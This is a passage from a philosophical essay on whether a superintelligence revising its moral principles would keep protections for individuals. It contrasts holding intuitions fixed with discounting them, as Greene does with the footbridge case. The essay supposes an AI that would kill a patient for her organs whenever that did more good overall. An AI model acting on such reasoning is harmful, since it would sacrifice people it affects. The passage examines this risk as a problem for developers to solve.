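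So the outcome depends on whether the new principles cover people regardless of their abilities, and whether they limit what anyone may do to one person for the sake of others. Whether a superintelligence keeps those two features depends on what it holds fixed while it revises everything else. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid, and later explained it as the motion of particles. They never concluded that fires were cold, because any theory that implied this would have been wrong. A superintelligence could treat some moral judgments the same way. If it is sure that a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for her organs, it will reject any principle that says otherwise, and breaking dignity into other principles will not endanger her. If it treats that judgment as Greene treats our reaction to the footbridge case, as a feeling to explain and then discount, she is safe only as long as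 killing her would not do more good overall.

Developers can't solve this by telling a superintelligence to hold every human conviction fixed. Aristotle was sure that some people were slaves by nature, and many people today are sure that a pig's suffering hardly matters. Developers would have to choose which cases to hold fixed. Nearly everyone would include the case of the patient and her organs. The unconscious man in the paper hat is a harder choice, because people who have thought carefully about him disagree about whether anyone wronged him.
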